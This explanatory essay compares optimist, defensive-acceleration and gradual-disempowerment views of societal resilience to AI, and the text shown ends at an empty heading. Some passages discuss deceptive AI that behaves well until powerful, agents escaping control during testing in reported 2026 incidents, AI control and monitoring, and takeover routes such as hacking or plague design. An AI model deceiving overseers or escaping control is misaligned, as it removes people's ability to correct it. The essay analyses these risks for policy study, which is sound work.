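# Societal resilience to AI: what optimists and structural-risk theorists agree on

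## What societal resilience means and who argues for it

Societal resilience to artificial intelligence is a society's ability to keep or recover what matters in it when AI causes harm or disruption. The harm may be a shock, such as a large cyberattack or the leak of a model that helps people make weapons. It may also be drift, a slow change with no single damaging event, such as institutions coming to depend less on people. Resilience policy includes backup systems, early-warning networks and public servants who still know how to do their jobs by hand. It complements prevention, which tries to stop anyone from building or releasing dangerous AI.

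Societal resilience has an unusual mix of supporters. Some expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, while others think it could end human control over economies and states. Both groups call for a society that can absorb harm and adapt, but they may or may not mean the same thing by it.

An imaginary welfare agency shows how the word "resilience" can mislead. An AI system reads the agency's applications, works out what each claimant should get and answers the appeals, while a small staff manages the contract with the supplier. One night attackers lock the agency's files. The supplier restores everything from backups, and payments go out the next day. A month later a woman asks why her benefit has stopped. Nobody on the staff can tell her or overrule the decision, because the people who used to decide such cases left years ago. The agency recovered very well from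 the cyberattack, but whether it is resilient depends on whether the word also covers the staff's ability to explain and overrule the system's decisions.

### Bouncing back and holding on

The most influential definition in the AI debate comes from Marchant and Stevens (2017), two law scholars at Arizona State University. In *Resilience*, they start with "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They think change is inevitable in complex systems, so they don't require a system to return to its original state. The aim is to manage change to "protect and preserve the core values and functions of the original system". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor adopted this definition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

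Marchant and Stevens treat resilience as one of four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution act before any harm, while liability and resilience act after it, though someone has to prepare the resilience measures in advance. Their example for precaution is research that makes a flu virus more contagious, where an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. They use AI as their example for resilience because in 2017 they judged the danger from superintelligent machines "diffuse and distant", but they say that serious, irreversible risks make a much stronger case for precaution. People who disagree with them about how bad and how permanent the harm from AI could be can therefore accept their definition of resilience and still reject their policy, and much of the later argument is about that disagreement.

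Part of their wording comes from ecology, where C. S. Holling gave the term its technical sense. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished resilience from stability, which people often confuse. Stability is a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system that returns faster is more stable. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist, with the same relationships between the parts. His best example is the spruce-fir forest of eastern Canada. An insect called the spruce budworm broke out there six times after the early 1700s and killed the mature balsam fir each time. Between outbreaks, the fir crowds the spruce and birch, which recover when an outbreak clears the fir. Holling argued that the forest persists because it is highly unstable.

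Two decades later, Holling (1996) renamed the two concepts in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance plus speed of return. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before the processes that control its behaviour change. A system can have more of one and less of the other, which Holling illustrated with later events in the budworm forests. In the 1950s and 1960s foresters sprayed insecticide, the trees survived, and the pulp industry built more mills. The forest grew more uniform, and both it and the local economy became more exposed to a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. Holling also found that the agencies in charge of such schemes grew short-sighted and lost public trust. His case studies cover forests, fisheries and grazing land, so they suggest a pattern for human institutions but don't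 establish one. He also looked for counterexamples and found a good one in warm-blooded animals, which flourish while keeping their temperature within a narrow band.

The welfare agency does very well on Holling's first measure but has already failed on his second, because control over its decisions has passed from officials to a model without any attack.

### Resilience of what, to what, and by whom

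Resilience in the ecological sense can be good or bad. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) point out in *From Metaphor to Measurement* that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient. They argue that before anyone can measure resilience, they have to specify "resilience of what to what", meaning which state of the system and which disturbances. The agency's payments are resilient to cyberattack, but its accountability to claimants was not resilient to a few years of convenient automation. The arrangement that replaced it may be very resilient, as a dictatorship can be, because nobody is left who could run the agency differently.

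Their worked example is a lake surrounded by farms. Phosphorus from fertiliser builds up slowly in the sediment, while the phosphorus in the water rises and falls quickly. When the sediment holds little phosphorus, the lake returns to clear water from any starting point. When it holds more, a tipping point appears, and the resilience of the clear state is the distance between the lake's usual phosphorus level and that tipping point. A pulse of runoff larger than that distance turns the lake turbid, and the turbid state then sustains itself. With still more phosphorus in the sediment, the clear state is no longer stable.

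The lake example shows how shock and drift are connected. The slow variable determines how large a shock the lake can absorb, and the water may look clear while that margin disappears. If societies work in a similar way, someone who cares only about cyberattacks still has reason to care whether the caseworkers have left. This is an analogy, though. Nobody has drawn the corresponding curve for a welfare agency, and it is not obvious which variables it would plot.

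Carpenter and colleagues add two more elements to resilience: how far a system reorganises itself rather than having order imposed from outside, and how well it can learn. They also describe borrowed resilience, as when a farming region survives drought only because the wider state subsidises it with imported supplies. If many regions do the same, the state's own survival may be in doubt. This suggests adding a third question to their two: who does the adapting? In the welfare agency's case, the supplier carried out the recovery from the attack. If every agency in the country relies on the same supplier, the country is less resilient than the agencies' fast recoveries suggest. And if AI systems carry out most of the supplier's response, society adapts in some sense, but people do little of the adapting.

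### Three groups

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal-technology view, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control and that its large effects will take decades. The label is slightly misleading, because it also covers electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of applications and from adoption, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Electric dynamos, for example, took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories around them. The argument rests mainly on adoption, so they say it would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. It would be weakened if AI quickly took over consequential work, but a run of impressive new models does not refute it. They want to protect democracy and a wide spread of power,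 including a free press and fair labour markets. Their policy centres on resilience, and they reject nonproliferation, which would limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

The second group favours defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, coined the term in a 2023 essay that answered the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, again calls for building technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without handing more power to central authorities. He links these aims because, where attack is easy, he expects either catastrophe or a strongman who poses as a protector and never gives up power. He does not commit to a date for advanced AI, but he takes seriously the possibility that it is only a few years away. He wants to preserve human agency, by which he means freedom from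 interference (by other people, governments or superintelligent machines) together with the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life.

The economist Glen Weyl is sympathetic to the emphasis on direction over speed, but he told Big Think that the defensive framing does not hold together for him: "Defensive of who, from what?" This is nearly word for word the ecologists' question, and it is fair because a government can present surveillance as defence. Buterin partly answers it by insisting on decentralisation, which rules out defences that work by making someone else more powerful. But decentralisation does not settle whose interests come first when protecting one person exposes another.

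The third group fears gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state without any coordinated AI takeover. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors made the case at a leading machine-learning conference in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They expect steady, unspectacular improvements in AI to be enough to cause this loss. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people, and that AI may remove that need. They want to protect human influence over the large systems that society runs on. They think its loss could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe, the sort of harm for which Marchant and Stevens would favor precaution.

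### Harm without a culprit

This third worry is one kind of structural risk. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objects to sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person does something unethical with it, because both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain. It adds a structural perspective, in which risk comes from incentives and competition among many actors. One older example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which on one reading helped to cause a war that few governments wanted. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but trains that run exactly as planned can still make a situation more dangerous.

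Their more recent case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that better engineers might have helped, but anyone in the job would have faced the same pressure.

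This gives a rough test: a risk is structural if changing the behaviour of one person or firm would hardly reduce it. With an avalanche, they suggest, it can be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set it off. The risk at the welfare agency is clearly structural by this test. Each manager who chose not to replace a retiring caseworker had a decent reason, because the system was cheaper and mostly right, and a manager who held out would have had the longest queues in the region. If any one of them were dismissed, the successor would do the same.

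Structural risk and drift overlap, but "structural" describes a risk's cause and "drift" its pace, so a structural risk can also end very suddenly. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main worry in 2019 was that AI might help states find one another's hidden nuclear forces and so push even defensive governments to strike first in a crisis.

The first two groups also fear serious harm from AI, so the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" don't neatly separate them from the third. Buterin says he fears that badly built superintelligence would bring either doom or "irreversible human disempowerment". He criticises people who want AI decentralised but care little about defence, partly because he thinks they have no good answer to humans as a whole losing power to AIs. If liability law proved too weak, he would want the capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for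 a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor rank inequality, concentrated power, eroded trust and democratic backsliding well above the catastrophes that most AI safety researchers discuss. These harms are mostly slow, and no single actor causes them. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about how far such harms can go, calling them extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

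### Agreement on actions, agreement on words

People who disagree this deeply can still reach substantive agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how participants in legal disputes agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it without settling fundamental principles. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) adds a second type, in which people accept an abstract formula such as freedom of speech but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein thinks such formulas are crucial to making constitutions, so agreement on the word "resilience" can have some value, though a minister couldn't use it to decide what to fund.

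Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea to AI policy. They applied it to the dispute between researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and researchers concerned with far more capable future systems. They proposed it for cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable for now and some shared practical problem is urgent, conditions that fit optimists and structural-risk theorists reasonably well. One of their candidates for agreement was measures against AI-made disinformation, since both groups of researchers need a public that can tell what is true. As a precedent, they cited a community of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. The community kept to concrete policy goals on which its members broadly agreed, and it helped lay the groundwork for the arms-control treaty of 1972.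 This case shows that the method can work, but it is thin evidence that the method works in general, because it is a single case chosen for its success.

They acknowledge that these agreements can fail. An agreement may be brittle because nobody has worked out when it would stop holding. It may settle on principles too vague to lead to action, which they call a worst-of-both-worlds outcome because the parties stop arguing about their differences and still get no policy. Or it may come too early and cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better measure.

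The first two failures suggest how to judge any proposed resilience measure. It is a *shared action* if all three groups would back it now, even for different reasons. Tested backups for the welfare agency are an easy case, because no group's view of AI gives it a reason to oppose them. A measure is a *conditional agreement* if the groups back it together only until some event or some level of AI capability. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the promotion of open models this way. They hope for consensus on most of the resilience policies they list, but they note that this one helps if AI is normal technology and could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it "for now", with readiness to change course.

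The groups have a merely *verbal agreement* if they use the same word for measures that protect different things, or if one group expects the measure to fail or do harm. Suppose everyone votes to make the agency more resilient. One official spends the money on restoring the system in an hour instead of a day, while another wants to rehire caseworkers with the authority to overrule the system. With a fixed budget, these plans compete, and each smooth recovery makes rehiring caseworkers harder to justify.

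## Resilience against sudden harm

The official who wants the agency's system running again within an hour is preparing for a shock. Narayanan and Kapoor also began their case for resilience with shocks, as did Buterin. Narayanan and Kapoor reason from how a technology moves from the laboratory into people's lives, while Buterin reasons from the kinds of government that survive when attacking is easy.

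### Many places to intervene

The central claim of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is that a new AI capability affects society only at the end of a long causal chain, once organisations have adopted products built on it. Benefits and risks therefore arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and users, firms and regulators get many chances to shape the result. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system. For example, a bank may require two people to approve a large transfer, and an AI can't remove that rule by improving its own design.

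Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An attacker searches social media for a company's employees, has a model write each of them a personal email, and then uses the passwords they give away. The model is asked only for a persuasive email, and a marketing department could make the same request. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps, which the request doesn't reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse bad requests can deter casual attackers but will never be the main defence. They would rather rely on mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff with security training. They reason the same way about biological weapons, where they would screen purchases of dangerous materials, and about AI that acts against its developer's intentions.

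This argument is convincing for phishing, because the email has to reach somebody's inbox before it can do any damage. It is less convincing for harms that can occur before AI is widely adopted. Slow adoption also holds back defenders. A hospital may take years to buy and install a better mail filter, while a criminal can switch to a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI, which suggests that they see the problem, but slow diffusion still both helps and hurts their argument.

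### Acting without knowing the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor object to trying to identify the worst outcomes in advance and prevent them, because nobody knows how likely those outcomes are. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck. There is no record of events similar to an AI catastrophe and no precise model of one, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policy are also uncertain, and a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies to requiring a licence to build a model, but not to paying for better defences.

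Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, measurements can't settle the question in the same way, because the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results, in the same class as the asteroid. They call it a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. But research might also show that the danger is real, and if the measurements of YR4 had been slow to arrive, a 2 per cent chance would have been a decent reason to start planning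 a deflection mission.

Their own answer is robustness, a preference for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This is why they choose resilience from Marchant and Stevens's four approaches, since it lets people prepare for harm they can't specify. Risk analysis and precaution require some knowledge of the risks before release, and they don't think anyone has it for AI. Liability applies after the harm, but its cause is often hard to establish, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

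Narayanan and Kapoor then widen the idea. A shock, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, need not hurt anyone. They want resilience to make harm less likely when a shock comes, and to make the harm less severe if it happens anyway. They don't put this in mathematical form, but a simple product shows the division of labour:

expected harm = P(shock) × P(harm, given the shock) × severity of the harm

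Nonproliferation aims to lower the first factor, and resilience the other two. At the welfare agency, training staff to spot suspicious emails lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and backups limit the damage if it does. Halving one factor halves the product, whatever the three values are, as long as the other two don't change. So Narayanan and Kapoor can reject probability estimates and still recommend policies without contradicting themselves. This reasoning doesn't work when a measure lowers one factor and raises another, because someone then has to judge which effect is larger.

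### Four kinds of policy

They sort resilience policies into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Useful whatever AI becomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
| Groundwork for defence and policymaking | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government, AI literacy | Yes |
| Measures that help in any future | Early-warning systems, defences against identified risks, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
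| Measures that spread AI and authority over it | Open model releases, AI widely available for defence, several regulators in place of one | Only if AI is normal technology |

They call the policies in every row but the last "no regret." If AI is normal technology, the policies in the last row widen access, which gives defenders good tools and avoids reliance on a single supplier or regulator. If somebody builds a superintelligence, the same policies could make it harder to control. These policies may therefore lower the severity of ordinary shocks and raise the probability of an extraordinary one.

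The phrase "no regret" covers only the disagreement about how powerful AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to incentives for defenders to adopt AI, but someone who worries that institutions are ceasing to need people could well regret those incentives, even if AI never becomes superintelligent. The agreement in the first row, on protecting fair labour markets, may be the abstract kind that Sunstein described, because people who share that aim disagree about minimum wages and trade unions.

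### Why Buterin connects defence with freedom

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argues that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people have to choose them deliberately rather than expect the pursuit of profit to lead to them. The choice matters for political freedom as well as safety because he thinks decentralised and democratic societies do best where defence is easy. A small community that can easily protect itself doesn't need to submit to a powerful neighbour. Where attack is easy, everyone has reason to fear everyone else, and he expects fighting until the strongest party takes over.

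Buterin briefly cites Switzerland, which could stay democratic behind its mountains, and the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, who long lived largely without states. He also contrasts island powers, which he thinks tend towards trade and openness, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. These examples are suggestive, but counterexamples are easy to find. Imperial Japan was an island power, and liberal democracies have lived for some eighty years with nuclear weapons, which they have to deter because they can barely defend against them. Buterin himself makes an exception for the lords and castles of feudal Europe. Castles were excellent for defence, but they protected the lord's power over the peasants as well as the peasants themselves. So he needs the narrower claim that easy defence makes people free when ordinary people control it.

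In *d/acc* he explains the programme by removing one of its three elements at a time.

If people build decentralised AI without also strengthening defences, they are hoping that spreading power widely will keep them safe. Buterin grants that this may prevent one feared group from ruling the world. But attacks would still be easy, so a catastrophe could still happen, and someone could still gain permanent power by offering protection.

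If defence is not decentralised, governments or companies centralise control for the sake of safety. In an extreme thought experiment, everyone wears a device that streams video and sound for machines to inspect. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and he cites Covid as evidence. He says that government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge airborne spread, and that coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates provoked a lasting backlash. The origin of the virus remains disputed, so the complaint about airborne spread is a safer example. It also fits his argument better, because a central authority's mistake misled people everywhere at once.

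Without "acceleration", people try to be safe by slowing technology or economic growth. Buterin's first objection is that delay does enormous harm. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024 that Germany was a significantly better country to live in during 1955 than during 1930, despite everything that happened in between. That comparison leaves out the people who didn't live to see 1955. His second objection is that restraint is unstable, because whoever cheats in the most plausible way gets ahead. He accepts that nuclear nonproliferation has worked so far, but he doesn't think such strategies can work forever.

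### A pandemic in 2042

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show what success would look like. Wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media have caught two earlier threats in time. Prediction markets now give a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases of a new disease. The day after scientists sequence the virus, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Within weeks, open-source instructions should allow any modern medical facility to make a vaccine. Most people do nothing yet and rely on the air filters already in buildings. One man with an immune condition asks his AI assistant, which runs on his own device, to recommend only restaurants with clean air. Two months later the outbreak is over, although simulations suggest that in the 2020s it might have been five times worse than Covid.

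In Buterin's scenario, only about 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice to put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home after a positive test. That is enough because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Buterin gives no figures for this step, but if each case would normally lead to four more, filters cut that to two, and 60 per cent of people then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8. The epidemic would shrink even if the other 40 per cent ignored the advice, so nobody has to enforce a lockdown.

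Buterin's example is fictional, so it illustrates how the measures would fit together but doesn't establish whether they would work. It doesn't require one authority to get everything right during the emergency. But somebody still has to pay for the filters years before anyone needs them, and the people who install the software update have to trust whoever wrote it.

### Whom to trust

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to filter out many unsafe AI systems themselves. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down, and nobody would give it more important work. Their main real example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and proved safer than its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose engineers had switched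 off the emergency brake before a 2018 crash, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped to cause these commercial results, partly because regulators could revoke licences.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their trust in organisations doesn't hold for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a company's product and neither the market nor regulators have imposed much discipline. One of their own examples raises another doubt. The software company Epic sold a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system looked accurate in Epic's internal tests, but it relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why complex models spread slowly in medicine,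 but the tool did reach hospitals despite its flaw. Their trust in organisations seems most justified where failures are visible and somebody is clearly accountable for them.

Buterin trusts central authorities less. He thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence leads to disaster, and he expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military. He wants protection that doesn't assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that a body created to prevent this will become a world government nobody can escape. This may explain why his 2023 essay pleased both accelerationists and people frightened of AI.

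The two positions overlap because Narayanan and Kapoor, like Buterin, want control at the lowest practical level, more often with the people who deploy and use a system than with its developer or a government. But for Narayanan and Kapoor that level is often an organisation overseen by a regulator, while for Buterin it may be a person with an air tester. At the welfare agency, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably want officials to set the system's limits and answer to an auditor. Buterin would probably want claimants to have their own way to check a decision, in case the officials and the auditor are both wrong.

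### When recovery is impossible

In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They think only a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. If they are right, backups and quick repairs would not help, because no society can recover from extinction and one failure is enough to cause it.

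Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a dangerously literal or foolish system would fail in small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. A deceptive system is a harder case, since it might behave well until it had enough power. They regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to improve detection. They also think nonproliferation would be brittle, because a single leak could undo it. All of this assumes that serious failures appear early and on a small scale. If they don't, their programme offers little protection against this shock.

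Buterin concedes more, saying that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from AI safety researchers, who told him that superintelligence might arrive in about six years, too soon for better defences. He responded by adding liability to his proposals and, if that proves too weak, the temporary cut in computing power. He calls both stopgaps because he expects anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later. A hostile AI could hack computers, design a plague, or persuade people to trust it and distrust one another, and in the longer run he relies on a field of defence against each. The list is sensible, but a machine much cleverer than the people who drew it up might find another route.

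Buterin also described to 80,000 Hours how a shock could defeat decentralisation. If rival AI systems all grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays constant. If the growth rate rises as they become more capable, a small lead widens. Suppose, for example, that each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its current capability, and that one system starts 10 per cent ahead of a rival whose capability would become infinite at time 1. At time 0.8 the leader is about 1.8 times as capable as its rival, and at time 0.9 it is 11 times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, that lets whoever finds it first collect all the other improvements too. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such fast take-offs. Buterin can't rule them out, and he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at perhaps 8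 or 9 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates groundless.

### What large groups can build

A second objection is that anything a small group can build, a large group can build too, along with many things the small group can't. If so, favouring technology that suits small groups won't stop a state or a big company from getting ahead. Much apparently decentralised technology also depends on large factories, including the solar panels a family uses to power its house.

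Buterin could best reply that a defender doesn't have to match the attacker. Encryption is useful to someone who couldn't hope to build a rival intelligence agency, provided it is easy to use and very hard to break. This answers part of the objection, but an easy defence against one kind of attack won't help if the larger party can choose another. Dependence on large producers is harder to answer. Buterin himself reports that the leading projects in most of the fields he wants to accelerate, including vaccines, are proprietary. Decentralisation often conflicts with ordinary business models because a product that anyone may copy is harder to sell. He therefore wants new ways of funding open projects that benefit everyone, and until those work well, his programme will rely on some of the concentrated producers he distrusts.

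This objection is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they expect law and competition to restrain large groups and don't expect small groups to outbuild them. Their position is therefore more open to challenge when the large group is the government, or a developer whose failures affect the public before any regulator sees them.

### How the positions have moved

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of AI agents in several incidents. In response, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, propose making companies liable for what their agents do and investing more in AI control, which means restricting and monitoring agents so that they can't do much harm even if they try. They think extra money would achieve more there than in alignment, the effort to give agents the right aims. They also want standards for how AI companies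 organise themselves, so that staff actually use the control methods that exist. They still prefer to deal with specific dangers one at a time. Cyberattack is the urgent one because agents can carry it out on their own, and Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between offence and defence.

They admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This concession is substantial because the causal chain placed the risks at deployment. An agent that escapes during a test never goes through a product launch, a cautious customer or a regulator, so most of the opportunities to intervene are lost. They also admit to being too confident that companies would take basic precautions and to underestimating how quickly AI could improve in uneven fields such as cybersecurity. But they argue that the agents misbehaved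 openly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This supports their expectation of early, visible warnings, at least for the incidents that people noticed.

These changes bring Kapoor and Narayanan closer to Buterin's view that the centre can be a source of danger, though they want to repair it with organisational standards and he wants to depend on it less. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander published on 28 November, Buterin (2026) applies this suspicion to safety-minded AI companies. Alexander had defended a "plan C" in which the companies most concerned about safety race ahead, use their lead to make a very powerful AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same plan as open national domination, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good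 guys". He draws on Alexander's own earlier idea that logical argument is an asymmetric weapon, which works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. To Buterin, a lead in AI looks much more like violence. The defensive tools he favours are supposed to be asymmetric in a similar way, more useful for protecting than for destroying.

Alexander replies that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He and Buterin therefore both want rivals to reach an agreement, and they differ most over what to do if the rivals can't.

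Buterin's alternative is still d/acc, now with more emphasis on AI itself. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he wants to distribute defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage, and he sympathises with laboratories that release open-weight models. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no single organisation could easily control the whole model. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also lists cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Open weights and split weights are very different remedies, since anyone can run an open-weight model but nobody could run a split one alone. The sandbox may come from a part of the essay where he considers what he would do if he were more convinced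 of superintelligence and more opposed to open weights.

In an earlier revision of their position, in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had presented resilience as a way to deal with potential catastrophes and should have been clearer that it also matters for more diffuse risks. AI companions had become common and flattering chatbots had contributed to what people call "AI psychosis", which surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. They concluded that institutions must be able to react quickly to effects nobody foresees. However, a quick reaction requires an identifiable event, and the caseworkers' departure from the welfare agency did not become an emergency on any particular day.

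## Gradual disempowerment and harm without a shock

Kulveit and colleagues think a whole civilisation could lose control of its institutions as gradually as the welfare agency lost its caseworkers. In their scenario, companies, ministries and broadcasters replace people with machines that are cheaper and better. Each machine does roughly what its owner asks, no AI rebels and nobody attacks, but eventually people can't change what their institutions do. Duvenaud, a co-author, teaches computer science at the University of Toronto and used to lead a team at Anthropic. In August 2025 he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that states have treated people well because they needed them.

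### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps and starts from the claim that economies, governments and other large systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning they mostly produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think two things maintain this alignment. *Explicit alignment* comes from deliberate choices, such as how people vote and what they buy. *Implicit alignment* comes from the systems' reliance on human work and thought. For example, a government planning an atrocity needs clerks to organise it and police officers to carry it out, and some of them will refuse, leak the plans or stall. Kulveit and colleagues suspect people overlook implicit alignment because nobody has seen a society without it.

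The third step is that both kinds of alignment weaken as institutions come to need people less. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. Companies make what households want because households have money, and most households have money because companies need their work. If machines do the work, wages shrink, and households lose much of the buying power that influences what companies make.

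People could get richer and still lose influence. If AI made an economy ten times larger while labour's share of income fell from 60 per cent to 10, total wages would rise by two thirds. But because wage earners would receive a much smaller share of income, companies would have less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

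The same reasoning applies to governments, which have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live off oil are the closest existing case of governments that can do without their people. Their rulers don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and political scientists have long associated oil wealth with weak democracy. AI could reduce a government's need for people further than oil does, because an oil state still needs them to staff its army and ministries. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one for more than half a century. This suggests that good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens, although Norway also kept taxing and employing its citizens, so it doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs them.

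Culture has also depended on people. A set of beliefs that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out, which kept culture within certain bounds. If machines do the work and also write most of what people read, those bounds may no longer hold.

Fourth, AI may be better than people at following bad incentives. Markets already reward some harmful things, such as addictive entertainment, and human employees sometimes have scruples about providing them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem for people choosing careers, suggests AI could outcompete human workers partly because it follows directions more ruthlessly.

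The fifth step is that these systems influence one another. Companies can use economic power to influence laws, which can then bring them more economic power. Companies and governments also shape the culture in which people decide whether any of this is a problem. Finally, if the systems drift away from human interests together, people may lose the ability to command resources, affect what happens and, in the worst case, keep themselves alive.

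The links between systems also make it hard to repair one of them with another. Suppose wages collapse and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a generous income. People can still eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues would say that this shifts the burden onto politics, because people who could once rely on both their jobs and their votes now have no wages to fall back on if politics fails them. At the welfare agency, this would mean many more claimants and still nobody who can overrule the system. Redistribution may well be the right policy, and its absence would be worse, but it protects people's incomes better than their influence.

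80,000 Hours explains that people could let this happen because the first adopters don't experience disempowerment. For example, a financial firm installs AI traders and beats its rivals, a politician hires AI advisers and wins, and everyone else copies them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. By then, officials may not understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them.

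The process could also begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. An assistant can disempower its user, for instance by distorting their picture of reality or leading them to value judgements that aren't really their own. If teams with disempowered users are still more productive, they will win the work, and the values behind that work may drift while people still hold every job. The number of people in an institution is therefore a poor measure of their influence.

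### Older versions of the worry

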